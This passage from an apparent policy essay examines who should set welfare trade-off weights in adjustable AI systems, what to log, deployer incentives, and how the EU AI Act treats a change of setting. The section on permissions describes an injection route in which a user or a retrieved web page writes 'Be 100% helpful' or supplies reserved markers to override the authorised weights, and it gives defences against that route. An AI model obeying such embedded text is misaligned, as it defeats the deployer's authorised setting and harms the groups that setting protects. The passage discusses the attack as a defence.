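This is a poor way to set a welfare default, though it may be convenient for weighting qualities of an answer. At τ = 1, scores of 2 for honesty and 0 for helpfulness become weights of (0.88, 0.12). If we add 1 to every helpfulness score, which doesn't change how any two answers compare, the weights become (0.73, 0.27). The targets also come from answers that labellers preferred, so if the rewards stood for groups of people, the network would bring back the implicit aggregation that an adjustable system was supposed to expose. And because the weights vary from prompt to prompt, nobody could tell the affected groups what the default is.

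### Who may change the setting

A sensible division is for the developer to fix the constraints and the range of allowed settings, and for a named person or body at the deploying organisation to choose the collective setting. Individual users should control only personal settings. The staff who run the system day to day don't need to be given permission to change the trade-off.

These permissions have little effect if ordinary text can override them. When the setting is a phrase such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", the model reads it in the same token sequence as the user's message and any retrieved documents. A user, or anyone whose web page the system retrieves, can write "Be 100% helpful". Reserved markers alone don't solve this, because a user may be able to type them too. The Preference Orchestrator method, for example, appends the weights to the prompt, each after a marker for its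 objective, so a user who types the same markers could supply a second set of weights.

The server should therefore take the setting from a separate field, check it against the permitted range, and strip the reserved markers from all other text. Stripping can't catch a contrary setting written in everyday words, so the developer also has to train the model on prompts that contain one and reward it for sticking to the authorised setting. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, deals with the general problem by ranking instructions by who gave them. Under it, quoted text and tool output have no authority by default.

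Methods that put the preference weights into adapters are less exposed to contrary instructions, because the model receives the weights as numbers that text cannot change. A persuasive prompt may still shift the answers. With either kind of method, a tester can run the same held-out cases with and without a contrary instruction and compare each group's returns.

### What to record

A log of changes should give the old and new settings, who made the change, when and why, and the returns that each group was expected to get. The setting alone is not enough, because Tsoi and Dönmez saw the effect of a weight change with the training data and the generation method. An entry of "p = 0" is therefore hard to interpret without the model version, the generation settings and the lookup table that translated the exponent into weights. Each decision should be linked to the log entry in force at the time,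 so that someone who complains in June about a decision made in March can find out which trade-off produced it.

Changes can also affect other systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper with support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, describes a hypothetical hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set its alarm thresholds afterwards. An update that makes the first system more accurate can make the second less reliable, even though the second is unchanged. Changing a welfare setting could have the same effect, so the people who run dependent systems need to be told about it.

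### Should the choice be postponed at all?

The best argument for postponing the choice of trade-off until after training is that deployers may know more about local conditions. A regional health office may know that its poorest patients also live furthest from a clinic, and a developer in another country probably doesn't. The original arguments for rewarded soups and similar methods also apply. The trade-off is explicit, and a council can change its priorities without retraining the model.

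A developer can get some of these benefits without giving deployers a control. Kim and colleagues suggest using a short list of policies during development, when the developer often can't specify suitable weights before seeing the policies they produce. The developer compares the candidates, perhaps together with the people affected, and releases one. If all the deployers would want roughly the same compromise, releasing a single policy is simpler and leaves less to go wrong. Leaving the choice to deployers makes sense only when they have good reasons to differ.

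One objection to letting deployers choose the setting is that it blurs responsibility. After a bad outcome, the developer can point out that the deployer chose the setting, and the deployer can reply that the developer offered it. Limiting the range of settings and logging each choice partly fixes this, because the developer can be held responsible for what every permitted setting does and the deployer for picking one. But a log only shows who made a choice, not whether it was reasonable, and a group that does badly at a permitted setting may still find that neither party accepts the blame.

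I would worry more about incentives.

A deployer may favour the users who pay, or the larger group. On the ellipse, a deployer whose income depends only on group 1's return would choose weights of (1, 0) and leave group 2 with nothing. Capping group 1's weight at 0.5 raises group 2's return to 2.24, but this deployer would always choose the cap, so the developer's limit would determine the setting. Offering an exponent instead of weights makes favouritism harder, because no value of p specifies which group to favour. It also restricts a deployer with a good reason to favour a particular group, such as making up for past neglect, and a determined deployer can still define the groups to suit itself. Publishing each group's returns helps only if the groups that lose out can complain to someone with the power to act.

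Numeric weights can give a false sense of precision. Kim and colleagues point out that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may find that weights of (0.75, 0.25) don't produce the behaviour she had in mind. They suggest a menu of presets for people who can't specify weights. A council can learn more from a preset labelled "group 1 gets 7.07 and group 2 gets 3.54" than from one labelled "p = 0". But the figures still depend on the reward models or measurements behind them, and whoever writes the menu decides which compromises to leave out.

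### What deployers can adjust today

Existing products offer controls over how a model answers. NVIDIA's SteerLM models, for example, accept a number at inference time for each of several attributes, including helpfulness, humour and toxicity. These numbers describe the answer rather than the weight given to anyone's interests. Many developers would prefer not to let deployers control some attributes, such as toxicity.

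OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 both let a business that builds on a model change many of the model's default behaviours through written instructions. For example, the business might confine the model to cooking questions or allow blunter feedback than usual. Both companies also set limits that no such instruction can remove. Neither document lets businesses set a numerical weight for each group's welfare or an inequality-aversion exponent, and SteerLM's attributes don't either.

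### How the EU AI Act treats a change of setting

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data and human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers carry out this "conformity assessment" themselves for employment and most other uses listed in Annex III.

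A later change can require a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". *Article 3*, point 23, on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A deployer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 25*. The original provider must then hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Article 43(4) requires the new assessment even if the deployer keeps the system for its own use and does not distribute it.

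It is unclear whether moving a setting counts. CERRE describes a nearly identical case, in which a retailer's HR department uses the vendor's interface to change the scoring weights for job candidates and lower the shortlist cut-off. The code and training data stay the same, but the system's risks may change. CERRE leaves the question open and asks for official guidance, which the EU's AI Office was preparing in June 2026.

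Article 43(4) contains an exception for changes that the provider determined in advance, but it covers only systems that continue to learn after release, which *Recital 128* describes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". It does not cover changes that a person makes by hand. The provider has a better argument under Article 3(23), because a change that the initial assessment foresaw is not a substantial modification. To rely on this, the provider should state the permitted range of settings in the assessment and include test results from across it. Without results from the far end of the range, the provider would have a weak basis for claiming that anyone foresaw the consequences of using those settings.

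The provider therefore chooses how wide a range of settings to assess. CERRE notes that a broader initial assessment shifts the burden of reassessment away from those who change the system later. A wider range also gives the provider more to test, and a provider that assesses itself may be tempted to declare a wider range than it has checked. A deployer that uses a setting outside the declared range risks becoming the provider. CERRE adds that, under the EU's general guide to product rules, a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

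The relevant provisions apply from different dates:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 3(23), the definition | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 43(4), the new assessment | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 25, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 25, for products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The last two dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus does not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 43, so the general date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* applies to that part. This makes little practical difference, because the Omnibus does postpone the requirements that an assessment has to check.

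Systems already in use before the postponed dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of design changes.
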